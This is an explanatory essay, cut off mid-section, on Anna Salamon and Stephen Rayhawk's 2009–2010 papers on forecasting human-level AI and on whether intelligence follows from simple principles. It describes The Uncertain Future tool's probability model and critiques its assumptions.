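# Anna Salamon and Stephen Rayhawk's 2009–2010 papers on forecasting AI and the intelligibility of intelligence

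## The authors, the conferences and AI forecasting in 2009

In 2009 and 2010 Anna Salamon and Stephen Rayhawk, researchers at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, co-wrote two short conference papers on forecasting artificial intelligence (AI). In *Changing the Frame of AI Futurism* (2009), Rayhawk, Salamon and colleagues presented The Uncertain Future, a web application that turns a user's beliefs about computers, brains and possible disasters into a probability distribution over the arrival of human-level AI. In *How Intelligible is Intelligence?* (2010), Salamon, Rayhawk and Kramár asked whether general intelligence follows from simple principles, since the answer bears on how suddenly AI will pass the human level.

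Human-level AI is AI that is broadly as capable as a human at reaching goals, though it need not match humans in every skill. A system could qualify even if it were better than any accountant at arithmetic but worse than a child at folding laundry. Rayhawk and colleagues often call this "strong AI".

Both papers are only a few pages long, and neither reports an experiment. The 2010 paper has five pages of argument and one of references. Each copy now online has a note that the version "contains minor changes", but the changes are not listed. Their reference lists cite web pages accessed in August 2012, so some of the editing happened well after the conferences.

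### The institute and the authors

Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute in 2000, according to the EA Forum's entry *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in January 2013. According to MIRI (2013), the name changed because Singularity University had bought the institute's annual conference, the Singularity Summit, and the two organisations wanted to avoid confusion. The online copies of both papers show the MIRI name, although the papers predate it.

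Salamon had been a researcher at NASA, according to Popular Science's *Singularity Summit 2009*. By October 2009 Salamon was a research fellow at the institute, according to David Wood's (2009) *Shaping the intelligence explosion*, a summary of Salamon's talk at that year's summit. The summit's host introduced Salamon as one of the newest members of the research staff. In the rough transcript of the talk, also titled *Shaping the intelligence explosion*, Salamon credits Rayhawk with the point that software can be copied, so the first digital intelligence is hard to make but the second and third only require copying.

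The 2009 paper has three other authors: Michael Anissimov, who belonged to the institute, and Thomas McCabe and Rolf Nelson, who were visiting fellows. The 2010 paper's third author, János Kramár of Harvard University, was also a visiting fellow. That status was informal. Salamon's *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis* offered room, board and, where necessary, airfare, but no other stipend.

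### Bellaterra and Munich

Rayhawk and colleagues presented their paper at the 7th European Conference on Computing and Philosophy (ECAP), held on 2–4 July 2009 at the Autonomous University of Barcelona's campus in Bellaterra. Jordi Vallverdú chaired the meeting, according to the call for papers, *ECAP 2008* (2008). ECAP is the European arm of the International Association for Computing and Philosophy. The 8th conference took place on 4–6 October 2010 at the Technical University of Munich. Klaus Mainzer edited its proceedings, *ECAP10* (2010), which include the paper by Salamon and colleagues.

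Both philosophy conferences had a track on "technological singularity and acceleration studies", led by Amnon Eden of the University of Essex. "Singularity" was the usual word for a point at which machines surpass humans and change becomes too fast to follow. In his invitation for 2009, which survives as the Lifeboat Foundation's *Call for Papers*, Eden asked for work on the reliability of technological forecasts and the nature of an intelligence explosion, among other subjects.

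The institute had an interest in filling such a track. Carl Shulman, who had spoken at the 2009 conference, relayed Eden's invitation for Munich to readers of the online forum LessWrong. In *Singularity call for papers*, he wrote that good papers could "help to legitimate and cultivate the field", that poor ones could do the reverse, and that the institute might pay travel costs. Salamon was the email contact for this funding.

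### The intelligence explosion and the dispute over speed

The phrase "intelligence explosion" comes from the mathematician I. J. Good, who suggested in 1965 that minds able to design smarter minds would set off a series of rapid improvements, with each machine better than its maker at designing the next one.

By 2009, researchers had described several ways an intelligence explosion could happen quickly. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, pointed out that a human-level AI would get faster even if nobody improved its software, because a chip twice as fast would let it think twice as fast. An AI could also acquire another AI's trained skills by copying the relevant file instead of repeating the training. Salamon added in the 2009 talk that developers could edit a digital mind and test the result within minutes, whereas evolution or schooling takes decades. These are good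 reasons to think that growth could be fast, but they don't give a rate, and Salamon claimed only that an explosion "may be sudden".

Takeoff is AI's growth from about human level to far beyond it. People call it abrupt or gradual depending on its speed, usually without saying how fast counts as abrupt. Salamon and colleagues write of "relatively abrupt" takeoff without specifying a number of days or years.

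The best-known argument over this took place on a blog in late 2008, between the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky. MIRI later published the posts as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" was slang for an AI improving its own abilities very quickly. Hanson opened with an imaginary firm, UberTool, which owns a set of tools that are good for improving one another. UberTool plans to keep its improvements to itself, repeat the process many times, and then suddenly expand to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance.

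Hanson's closest real example was the computing pioneer Douglas Engelbart. Engelbart saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, and in 1968 he demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to an audience of a thousand professionals. His team lost its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson thought a few key insights could not have been enough, because most tools also need thousands of small insights, which accumulate slowly across a large community of builders and users.

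Yudkowsky thought the difference lay in "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output turns into an input for its next improvement. Engelbart's loop was weak on this measure because the tools got better but the people designing them had the same brains as before. That seems a fair reply to the example, but it doesn't answer Hanson's general point, since an AI that designs AIs might also need thousands of small insights and have to find them one at a time.

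The debate mixed the question of how fast AI would grow with the question of whether a single project would leave all the others behind. Yudkowsky complained that one of Hanson's posts should have been titled "Local vs. Global Takeoff". In that post, Hanson listed factors that make competitors unequal, including "lumpy design", the degree to which quality depends on a few crucial choices rather than many small ones. Salamon and colleagues do not cite the debate, but in their 2010 paper they ask nearly the same question about intelligence.

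### How people dated AI

Forecasters used a few methods to predict when AI would arrive. The most explicit was hardware extrapolation, which meant estimating the brain's computing power and working out when computers would match it. The roboticist Hans Moravec started with the retina, which does the first processing of an image, including detecting edges. Engineers knew how much computation a robot needs to detect edges. Moravec scaled that figure up to the whole brain and got about 10¹⁴ operations per second.

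Bostrom compared this with a cruder estimate. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with some 5,000 synapses (connections) each, and signals cross a synapse about 100 times a second at perhaps 5 bits a signal. The product is 2.5 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, which Bostrom wrote as 10¹⁷ and treated as close to an upper limit. The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations per second. Reaching Moravec's figure would take a little over six doublings in speed, and reaching the upper limit would take about seventeen. With computers doubling in speed every 12 to 18 months, Bostrom expected the best machines to reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008, and the higher one between 2015 and 2024.

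The hardware forecast did well. By October 2005 IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, more than Moravec's estimate required. But in a postscript that month, Bostrom wrote that he saw no dramatic breakthrough in general AI. Fast enough hardware is at most a precondition for it. For the software, Bostrom had estimated that neuroscience would need fifteen years to learn enough about the brain's basic principles, which he called "a wild guess".

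The hardware target was also less certain than it seemed. The same postscript gives an estimate of about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second for simulating a whole brain at the level of detail then planned by the Blue Brain project, a Swiss attempt to model brain tissue neuron by neuron. The estimates now covered more than five orders of magnitude (factors of ten). At Bostrom's doubling times, that is a spread of 18 to 26 years, not including any uncertainty about software.

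The inventor Ray Kurzweil used trend curves on a larger scale. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he argued that technological progress accelerates in a regular way, and he extended the curve to predict dates. Many other people had conflicting theories of acceleration. The organisers of the conference *Accelerating Change 2004* put the singularity 20 to 140 years away, depending on which theorist or futurist one believed.

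Other forecasts relied on expert judgement alone. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, replied to Kurzweil in 2002 that human-level AI needed fundamental conceptual advances: "Maybe we'll have it in five years, maybe it will take 500 years". He doubted it would take as long as 500. His forecast is arguably the most informative of these because he made clear how uncertain he was. Bostrom did something similar in March 2008, when he put the chance of superintelligence (AI much smarter than the best humans in practically every field) by 2033 at under 50%.

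Rayhawk and colleagues acknowledged that people had seriously forecast single parts of the problem, such as the cost of computing power or the economic effects of robots. But they knew of few or no attempts to combine these parts using the best formal tools.

### Distributions over dates

A probability distribution over dates divides 100% among all the years in which an event might happen, with a share set aside for "never". The shares up to and including a given year add up to the chance that the event has happened by then. Bostrom's remark gives this total only for 2033, putting it somewhere below 50%. It doesn't specify whether the rest of the probability falls in the 2040s or after 2200.

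McCarthy's remark covers more of the curve, and it shows why a bell curve (the normal distribution) is a poor choice here. A bell curve is symmetric, so if it were centered 50 years after McCarthy spoke and stretched to 500 years after, it would also have to stretch back to 400 years before he spoke.

A log-normal distribution avoids this problem. A quantity X is log-normal if its logarithm, ln X, follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Equal distances along the curve represent equal ratios, so "ten times longer" and "ten times sooner" are equally far from the middle, and X cannot be negative. The median is e^μ, and the mean is e^(μ + σ²/2), which is always higher because long waits raise it.

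The shape also appears when someone multiplies several uncertain numbers, as in Bostrom's count of neurons, synapses, signals and bits. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, and sums of many independent quantities tend towards a bell curve.

If McCarthy's 5 and 500 years bound the middle 95% of a log-normal distribution, the median wait is 50 years, ten times the lower figure and a tenth of the upper one, and the mean is about 100 years. McCarthy gave no such percentage, so this is only an illustration.

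The word "heavy-tailed" describes what happens far out. The usual yardstick is the exponential distribution, which fits events with the same chance of happening every year, such as the decay of an atom. Under it the chance of still waiting after t years is e^(−λt) for some rate λ, so it halves again and again at fixed intervals. A distribution is heavy-tailed if its own chance of still waiting eventually exceeds any such curve, however slowly that curve falls. Here is the illustrative log-normal beside an exponential with the same 50-year median:

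| Still no human-level AI after | Exponential | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 50% | 50% |
| 200 years | 6% | 12% |
| 500 years | 0.1% | 2.5% |
| 1,000 years | 0.0001% | 0.5% |

The log-normal is heavy-tailed in this strict sense for any positive σ, because its tail shrinks roughly like e^(−(ln t)²/2σ²) and (ln t)² grows more slowly than any multiple of t. So waiting can make the expected remaining wait longer. After 200 years with no result, the exponential forecaster still gives even odds of one within the next 50 years, while the log-normal forecaster gives even odds of one within about the next 110.

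A log-normal distribution has a heavy tail, but its logarithm follows a bell curve, which has very thin tails. The probability it gives to very large values therefore depends on how wide someone makes it. If someone reads Bostrom's 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ as the ends of the middle 95% of a log-normal for the computing power that a brain simulation needs, the Blue Brain figure of 2 × 10¹⁹ lies about five standard deviations out on the log scale. A value that high would have a probability of less than one in a million, yet Bostrom was discussing it as a serious possibility seven years after the paper came out.

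## Changing the Frame of AI Futurism: from single stories to probability distributions

Several analysts had argued that there is a substantial chance of human-level AI this century, and that its effects would be at least comparable to those of human language or the industrial revolution. Rayhawk and colleagues argue that if there is a non-negligible chance that both claims are true, AI deserves the best forecasting tools available. They think the two usual tools, trend extrapolation and detailed scenarios, are badly suited to the job.

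Trend extrapolation, Kurzweil's method, works only while the conditions behind the data last. Moore's law, the doubling of transistors on a chip about every two years, held for decades, but a nuclear war could end it, and the past data don't show how likely that is.

Detailed scenarios, by contrast, cover too few of the plausible futures. So many things could vary that a forecaster would need a great many scenarios, and the best-known futurists offer one each. People also tend to trust a specific, easily pictured story too much. "Changing the Frame of AI Futurism" cites the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who described the conjunction fallacy in 1983. Two events together can never be more probable than either one alone, but people often judge that they are. In one experiment, a group of professional forecasters estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union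 would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then break off. The second group gave higher estimates, apparently because the invasion supplied a reason for the break.

A story about AI has many steps, and the whole story can be unlikely even when each step is likely. If it has five independent steps and each is 80% likely, the probability that all five happen is 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

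### What 95 predictions showed

Rayhawk and colleagues wrote that futurists confidently predict specific scenarios while others confidently disagree, but they did not count any predictions. Armstrong and Sotala (2012) did so in *How We're Predicting AI*, using a database of 257 predictions about AI since 1950. Of these, 95 gave some indication of when AI would arrive. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single date for human-level AI, using the midpoint when the forecaster gave a range.

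Gaps of fifty years between predictions were common, so most of the dates must be badly wrong no matter when AI arrives. But the study is weaker evidence of overconfidence, because Armstrong's method removed whatever uncertainty the forecasters had expressed. The midpoint rule would turn John McCarthy's range of "five years" to "500 years" into a single date, about 2254. The study also didn't measure how vivid the predictions were, so it can't confirm that vividness caused these problems.

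Its best-known result, that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, was wrong. Armstrong and Sotala reported that 21 of 62 expert predictions and 13 of 33 non-expert ones fell 16 to 25 years ahead. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced the error to a misread spreadsheet column, which recorded whether a prediction relied on "expert authority", not whether the person making it was an expert. Ray Kurzweil and Hans Moravec, among others, appeared in both groups. Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction and noted that Grace could find the mistake because the data were public.

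Predictions in the same dataset did differ by occupation. For predictions made since 2000, AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* gives a median of 2033 for people working on artificial general intelligence (AGI), 2051 for other AI researchers, 2031 for futurists and 2101 for everyone else. In Armstrong's own recount, which Grace published, every group except "other" still favoured dates 10 to 25 years away. So forecasters still disagree after the correction, partly along professional lines. It is also hard to know which profession to believe, since people who expect AI soon are presumably more likely to work on it.

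Armstrong and Sotala also reviewed research on when experts perform well. Being able to break a problem into parts helps, and getting quick feedback helps even more. Forecasters of human-level AI get almost no feedback, but they can at least break the problem into parts.

### How The Uncertain Future works

The Uncertain Future was an attempt to do this for anyone with a web browser. Most of the development took place in the summer of 2008, and the release was announced on 12 December 2009, five months after the Bellaterra conference, according to the notes published with the code (Singularity Institute, *Uncertain Future*). The institute later made the code open source.

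According to The Uncertain Future's *Visualizing "The Future According to You"*, the questions cover four subjects: whether human-level AI is possible in principle, how long it would take under business as usual, what happens if a catastrophe interrupts research, and what happens if people find ways to make researchers smarter. Users answer the first with a single probability and most of the others by adjusting curves. Expert opinions appear beside the questions so that users can rely on them for subjects they know nothing about, such as nuclear war.

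Users first consider neuromorphic AI, which programmers would make by copying the brain in software without needing to understand how it works. *A5 Math*, one of the application's help pages, gives this formula for each year t:

P(neuromorphic AI by t) = P(possible in principle) × P(enough hardware by t) × P(enough brain knowledge by t)

The first factor is the same in every year. For the third, users set a log-normal distribution over the number of years from 1950, roughly when serious AI work began, until neuroscientists know enough.

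The hardware factor is more complicated. The best-funded project has enough hardware if

computing per dollar > computing needed ÷ money available.

Users choose log-normal distributions for the computing needed and the money available, so the threshold on the right is also log-normal. On the log scale, its mean is the difference of the two means, and its variance is the sum of the two variances. If a user's best guesses are 10¹⁷ operations per second and a billion dollars, the best guess for the threshold is 10⁸ operations per second per dollar. If one standard deviation is a factor of 10 for each guess, it is a factor of 10^√2, or about 26, for the threshold. The left side rises with Moore's law and then levels off towards a ceiling that depends on when the user expects Moore's law to end.

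Non-neuromorphic AI is the other route. The Uncertain Future's *Frequently Asked Questions* defines it as human-level AI designed without copying the brain's architecture, with "a theory of intelligence as its guiding force". Here users don't break the problem down at all. They set one log-normal distribution for the year of arrival. The Uncertain Future's *A6 Math* then combines the two routes, treating them as independent:

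P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A)P(B)

The subtraction is there because the sum counts futures with both kinds of AI twice.

Users set yearly rates for catastrophes rather than dates. For nuclear war, they enter a typical rate and a spread around it for both 2010 and 2070. *A8 Math* adds a hidden quantity, "disaster-proneness", drawn from a bell curve once per run, so a world unusually prone to nuclear war in 2010 is still unusually prone in 2070. If the rates up to year T add up to R, the chance of at least one war by then is 1 − e^(−R), averaged over all possible values of disaster-proneness. *A8 Math* treats other disasters the same way, and the rule above combines the two kinds.

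The last addition is smarter researchers. In *A9 Math*, a calendar year can contain more than one "research year". The developers start with 100,000 researchers, add the number of ordinary researchers who could do the same work as the adults selected as embryos for scientific ability, and multiply the total by the effect of other enhancements. If embryo selection added the equivalent of 50,000 researchers and other methods made everyone 20% more productive, each year would contain 1.2 × 150,000 ÷ 100,000 = 1.8 research years. AI that would otherwise have arrived in 2060 arrives in 2050 if ten extra research years have built up by then. This treats a million people working for one year as equal to a thousand people working for a thousand years, which is hard to believe of any science where some results depend on earlier ones.

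Finally, *A10 Math* uses the same combination rule to calculate the chance that either AI or a disaster has ended business as usual by a given year.

### A worked example

For the question on non-neuromorphic AI, users could load curves that the developers had derived from published remarks. Each curve is set by the mean and standard deviation of the base-10 logarithm of the number of years after 1950. The presets for Nick Bostrom and Jeff Hawkins, who wrote *On Intelligence*, both have a mean of 2.0, with standard deviations of 0.2 and 0.1 respectively. Both curves therefore have a median of 2050, which is 10², or 100, years after 1950.

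The year 2026 is 76 years after 1950, and the logarithm of 76 is 1.88. For Bostrom's preset this is 0.6 standard deviations below the mean, which leaves a 28% chance of arrival by 2026. For Hawkins's it is 1.2 standard deviations below, which leaves 12%. The presets for Moravec, McCarthy and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter work in the same way:

| Preset | Mean, spread | Median | By 2026 | By 2070 |
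|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 1.954, 0.05 | 2040 | 7% | 99% |
| Bostrom | 2.0, 0.2 | 2050 | 28% | 65% |
| Hawkins | 2.0, 0.1 | 2050 | 12% | 79% |
| Hofstadter | 2.17, 0.1 | 2098 | 0.2% | 18% |
| McCarthy | 2.30, 0.2 | 2150 | 2% | 13% |

This shows why distributions are useful. Moravec's preset has the earliest median, but Bostrom's gives four times the chance of AI by 2026 because it is much wider. Anyone comparing only the medians would wrongly conclude that Moravec's gives the higher chance.

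The numbers are also much more exact than the remarks they are based on. Bostrom had said only that superintelligence by 2033 was less than 50% likely. His preset gives 34% for human-level AI by that year, but a spread of 0.1 would give 21% and fit the remark equally well. The remark attributed to Hawkins, that non-neuromorphic AI will come before neuromorphic AI, contains no date, and the developers supplied 2050 themselves. McCarthy had allowed for AI within five years of 2002, but his preset gives that a probability of about 0.3%. Users could change all these settings, but the developers warned in the FAQ that people who start from a default usually adjust too little.

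Starting the forecast in 1950 causes another problem. Bostrom's preset puts about 13% of its probability on the years before 2010, when human-level AI had not arrived. Removing that share and rescaling the rest lowers the chance of arrival by 2026 from 28% to 16%. The developers don't mention this step in their written explanation.

If a user assigns a probability of 90% to AI being possible in principle, 80% to there being enough hardware by 2026 and 10% to there being enough knowledge of the brain, then neuromorphic AI has a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1, or 7%. Combining this with Bostrom's 28% for the other route gives 0.07 + 0.28 − 0.02 = 0.33. With a 10% chance of disaster and no enhanced researchers, the chance that business as usual has ended by 2026 is 0.33 + 0.10 − 0.03, or 40%.

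The example also exposes a flaw. The "possible in principle" probability multiplies only the neuromorphic route's probability, so a user who is certain that human-level AI is impossible and then loads Bostrom's preset still gets a 28% chance of it by 2026. The user can't easily fix this in the second answer, because a log-normal distribution gives "never" no probability.

If the 28% is conditional on AI being possible, the first answer, the probability that AI is possible, should multiply the combined probability of both routes. With even odds that AI is possible and the other inputs unchanged, the result would be 0.5 × (0.08 + 0.28 − 0.02), or 17%. The published formula gives 31%.

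### Independence and the missing route

The developers also acknowledge in the FAQ that they treated a user's uncertainties as independent when they aren't. For example, if a working copy of the brain has to include every neuron, it will need both more computing power and better brain scanning than if a coarse copy is enough.

Suppose hardware and brain knowledge each have a 50% chance of being ready by some year. The chance that both are ready is 25% if they are independent and 50% if they always become ready together, so assuming independence when the two are correlated makes early AI look too unlikely. It also makes a long delay look too unlikely. If each of the two routes to AI has a 50% chance of failing by 2070, the chance that both fail is 25% under independence and 50% under perfect correlation. The developers also concluded that their model puts too little probability on both very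 early AI and long stagnation, even though their paper has "heavy-tailed" in its title.

The paper describes a more flexible approach, the continuous-time Bayes net. An ordinary Bayes net is a diagram of causes and effects in which the probability of each effect depends on the state of its causes. In the continuous-time kind, anything can change at any moment, at a rate that depends on the current state of everything that influences it. Such a net could represent a limited war that slows chip-making for a decade and delays AI without ending research. In the application as built, a disaster ends the run, and the project's budget is a single unknown number that never changes. Rayhawk and colleagues say they fixed one structure in advance, and that they hoped to build a platform to which other people could add parts.

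One defence is that nobody should have taken the tool for a finished forecast. In the 2012 LessWrong discussion *[LINK] Nick Szabo*, a commenter praised it as the most reasonable public tool for getting a coherent opinion about AGI out of someone. Someone answered in a note that the software was "mostly supposed to be a conceptual demonstration", and that a better one would learn from historical data. The archived thread doesn't identify who wrote the note, so it can't count as the developers' own account, but it fits the paper, which calls the application "an early trial project". It fits less well with the announcement in *The Uncertain Future Forecasting Project Goes Open-Source* (2011), which promised "rigorous, scientific forecasts". This defence excuses the model's simplicity but not the mistake over "possible in principle", which could mislead the sceptics the first question was for.

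A bigger gap in the model has since become clear. Today's leading AI systems learn from enormous amounts of data, and their developers don't work from a theory of intelligence that explains the result. They don't copy the brain either, so the systems are strictly non-neuromorphic under the model's definition. Training them takes vast amounts of hardware and money, but users answered no questions about either for the non-neuromorphic route. They covered that whole route with a single guess, while the detailed part of the model describes a kind of AI that hasn't arrived.

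The model also stops when it reaches AI, a catastrophe or the year 2070, so it can't estimate how fast AI would improve after reaching the human level.

### Scenarios and models since

Scenarios can continue past that point, which is one reason people still write them. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a detailed story about the next few years of AI with two alternative endings. It is close to what Rayhawk and colleagues warned against, since it is specific, easy to picture and has a year in its title. But writing a story requires deciding how its parts fit together, such as what a government does after a particular breakthrough. Readers can object to that decision, whereas The Uncertain Future has no way to represent such a dispute.

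The group also had a probabilistic model when it published the story, and it has since built a better one. In AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), readers can replace the group's guesses with their own, much as users of The Uncertain Future could. The group says that a model lets it weigh its reasons "transparently and explicitly", instead of in its members' heads. The improvements moved its median date for the full automation of coding by three to five years. A change like that is easier to make to a distribution than to a story called *AI 2027*.

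The newer model is still very sensitive to assumptions that nobody can check yet. It relies on the "time horizon" of AI systems, which is the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long those tasks take people. Kwa writes in *Thomas Kwa's Shortform* that the time horizon has doubled every six to seven months over the long run. The forecast depends on whether the doublings speed up. If the next one takes 6.5 months and each takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 65 months. If each takes only 5% less, they need 130 months, and if the pace stays constant, they never finish. Kwa reports that changing one such parameter can move the model's date for the first fully automated coder anywhere between 2028 and 2050, and that there is little data on its true value. The modellers can at least identify the parameter they disagree about, which was one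 of the main benefits that Rayhawk and colleagues hoped for.

Putting a forecast into probabilities doesn't make it accurate. Superforecasters have excellent records on short-range questions and are about as careful with probabilities as anyone. According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, those in one large tournament gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070. Their definition was demanding, requiring cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or an equally profound transformation. It is too early to score that forecast, but in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of shorter-range ones. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Todd was more bullish than most and had predicted a score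 of 32% on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026, but models reached 94% by September.

One miss of this kind proves little, because events with a 5% probability do happen, but many misses in the same direction suggest a shared error behind forecasts that looked separate. The Uncertain Future's developers had described this possibility in their FAQ, writing that all the technologies "could be faster than you think".

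## How Intelligible Is Intelligence? The theory and the evidence

The Uncertain Future's developers assumed that AI that doesn't copy the brain would come from a theory of intelligence. In their 2010 paper, Salamon and colleagues asked whether intelligence has a compact theory at all. They defined the intelligibility of intelligence as the extent to which simple principles, like those of physics, are enough to yield efficient algorithms for general intelligence, without a large collection of special-case solutions.

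"How Intelligible Is Intelligence?" starts from two opposing views. John McCarthy said that human-level AI might need "1.7 Einsteins, 2 Maxwells, 5 Faradays and .3 Manhattan Projects", with the Manhattan Project coming after the conceptual breakthroughs. The remark is optimistic in one way, because Einstein and Maxwell found short theories that explain a great deal, and McCarthy expected intelligence to have one too. Guillén Torres, who dates the remark to 1978 in *The True Father of Artificial Intelligence*, treats it as an admission of defeat. In slides decades later, McCarthy (2004) still called understanding intelligence a difficult scientific problem of the kind that people solve.

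The psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby held the opposite view. In 1994 they compared the mind to a Swiss army knife, a set of separate tools, each evolved to solve a problem our ancestors faced. If they are right, AI researchers will have to collect specialised techniques for one domain after another.

*Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) takes an intermediate position, describing general intelligence as a large system of specialised, interdependent processes. Such a mind has many tools, but a theory could still explain how they fit together.

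### Three things that could be simple

"Intelligible" can mean that the learning algorithm is short, that a theory explains why the algorithm works, or that people can interpret the mind it produces. A system can have one of these properties without the others. For example, natural selection is a very short algorithm, but it produced brains that nobody can interpret.

Today's language models are similar. Programmers can write the core of the training procedure in a few hundred lines of code, but as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) put it in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, people specify how models learn and not what they learn. The theory of why training works is partly developed. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) argues that a "mechanics" of learning is emerging, partly from simplified networks that mathematicians can solve exactly. The future tense in the title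 suggests that even the theory's supporters don't think it is finished.

Salamon and colleagues don't separate these meanings. Most of their theoretical results are about short algorithms, while their evidence from brains is about finished minds, so the two kinds of evidence support each other less than the paper implies.

### General-purpose computers and learners

Their first theoretical point is that general-purpose computers exist. The Church–Turing thesis holds that one simple kind of machine can carry out any computation that any other machine can. It doesn't cover how much time, memory and code the computation takes, so it was an empirical discovery that one simple design is practical for so many tasks. Salamon and colleagues count this in favour of intelligibility, since an AI needs hardware and simple hardware works. This is weak support, because a computer can run a million special-case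 tricks as easily as one elegant algorithm.

Universal induction, an idealised method of prediction, is more relevant. It weights every program that could have produced the data so far, halving the weight for each extra bit of length, so a program 10 bits longer than another gets about a thousandth of the weight. After 010101, the short program that repeats "01" gets most of the weight. With infinite computing power and enough data, universal induction predicts any source at least as well as any computable predictor. Salamon and colleagues point out that such algorithms fit in 100 lines of Python.

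Nobody can run those 100 lines to completion, though, and predictors that people can run face a limit. Legg, in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, measured the complexity of a sequence by the length of the shortest program that generates it. He proved that any computable predictor able to learn every sequence up to complexity n must itself have a complexity of about n. The proof is short:

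1. Take any predictor and build a sequence by always writing the opposite of its next guess.
2. The predictor is wrong about every symbol, however long it watches.
3. The program that writes the sequence only has to contain the predictor and a few extra lines, so the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor.

A simple predictor therefore fails on some simple sequence, and a very general one has to be complicated. Salamon and colleagues cite Legg's 2008 thesis for the optimality of universal induction but don't mention this limit. No elegant predictor can predict everything, but one could still predict the world, because events in the world aren't arranged to defeat a particular algorithm.

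They also cite a way to automate the search for fast algorithms. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, described a program that begins with a formal specification of a problem. It spends 10% of its time going through all possible mathematical proofs, checking for any that prove some program solves the problem within a stated time limit. It spends another 10% calculating those limits for the input x. The other 80% goes on running whichever program currently has the lowest limit. If t(x) is the provable limit of the best program, then

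running time ≤ 5 × t(x) + d × (time to calculate t(x)) + c

where d and c don't depend on x. Suppose that a much faster way to multiply large tables of numbers exists and nobody has found it. Hutter's program would already be within a factor of 5 of its speed on large enough tables.

However, c is at least on the order of 40 × 2^(L+1), where L is the length in bits of the proof that the best program works. For a proof of only 1,000 bits, c is more than 10³⁰² steps. A machine performing 10¹⁸ steps a second since the Big Bang would have completed fewer than 10³⁶.

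Salamon and colleagues acknowledge that the constant is impractically large, and that universal induction doesn't show whether similarly general algorithms can run on real hardware. They don't mention that the theorem also doesn't help with poorly specified problems, a restriction Hutter states plainly. Most of what people need intelligence for is poorly specified, including raising a child and choosing a research topic.

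### No Free Lunch and a regular world

The No Free Lunch theorems seem to count against any general learner. Suppose someone has labelled three of four photographs "cat" or "dog", and a learner must guess the label of the fourth. Two labelings of the full set match the three known labels, one in which the fourth photograph is a cat and one in which it is a dog. If all labelings are equally likely, every method of guessing is right 50% of the time. One learner can do better than another only if its assumptions about which labelings are likely fit the actual world better.

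Salamon and colleagues argue that if one kind of general intelligence is useful for many tasks, those tasks must have something in common for it to exploit. So general intelligence requires pervasive regularities in the world. This is the best argument in their theory section, but it's conditional, and in 2010 they had no measurement of how much regularity different tasks share.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that if all datasets are equally likely, as the theorem assumes, almost all of them look like noise. The chance that a random string of bits can be compressed by even 20 bits is less than one in 500,000. Real datasets compress easily, so they are nothing like the theorem's typical dataset.

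They then tested whether neural networks are biased toward simple patterns in general or only in the domain that engineers built them for. They rearranged tables of data, on subjects such as advertising clicks and flight delays, into the shape of images and trained vision networks on them. The tables had no spatial structure, yet the networks still learned patterns that provably carried over to new cases. Language models were also biased toward number sequences that short formulas can generate, even with random weights and no training.

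This is good evidence that one fairly simple learner can work in many domains. It doesn't show how much data or computing power that learner needs to reach human level.

### Blum's speedup theorem

The paper's account of its next result is wrong, or at least badly worded. Salamon and colleagues write that the computer scientist Manuel Blum proved in 1967 "a limit to the power of any effective procedure for accelerating other computations". The speedup theorem is close to the reverse. Weisstein's *Blum's Speed-Up Theorem* gives a standard version, which says there is a yes-or-no problem such that, for any program that solves it in time T, another program solves it in time proportional to at most the logarithm of T. If the first program takes 10^1,000,000 steps on some large input, the second takes a few million, give or take a constant factor. The same is true of the second program, and so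 on without end, so the problem has no fastest program, or even one close to the fastest possible.

Hutter notes that no program can compute the whole sequence of ever-faster programs, so the speedups exist but no general method produces them all. His own algorithm avoids this problem by ignoring programs that have no proof of correctness. *How Intelligible Is Intelligence?* also uses wording that resembles the title of a later article, Blum's *On effective procedures for speeding up algorithms* (1971), so it may cite the wrong paper.

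Salamon and colleagues build on this mistake when they infer that for some physical processes, the fastest known way to predict the outcome may be to let the process run. The physicist Stephen Wolfram has argued for a similar idea, which he calls "computational irreducibility". The claim may be true, but the speedup theorem doesn't support it, because the theorem is about problems for which a faster method always exists. And even if some processes are unpredictable, they are unpredictable for every mind, whether it runs on one elegant principle or many tricks, so the claim doesn't help decide between McCarthy's view and the Swiss army knife view.

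### Bigger brains

Salamon and colleagues argue that if intelligence is intelligible, evolution should be able to make an animal smarter by adding more of the brain structures it already has, as engineers make a parallel computer faster by adding circuits. If intelligence isn't intelligible, adding more of the same structures should do little. They compare this second case to the Manhattan phone book, where no simple edit to the first half will produce the thousands of numbers in the second half.

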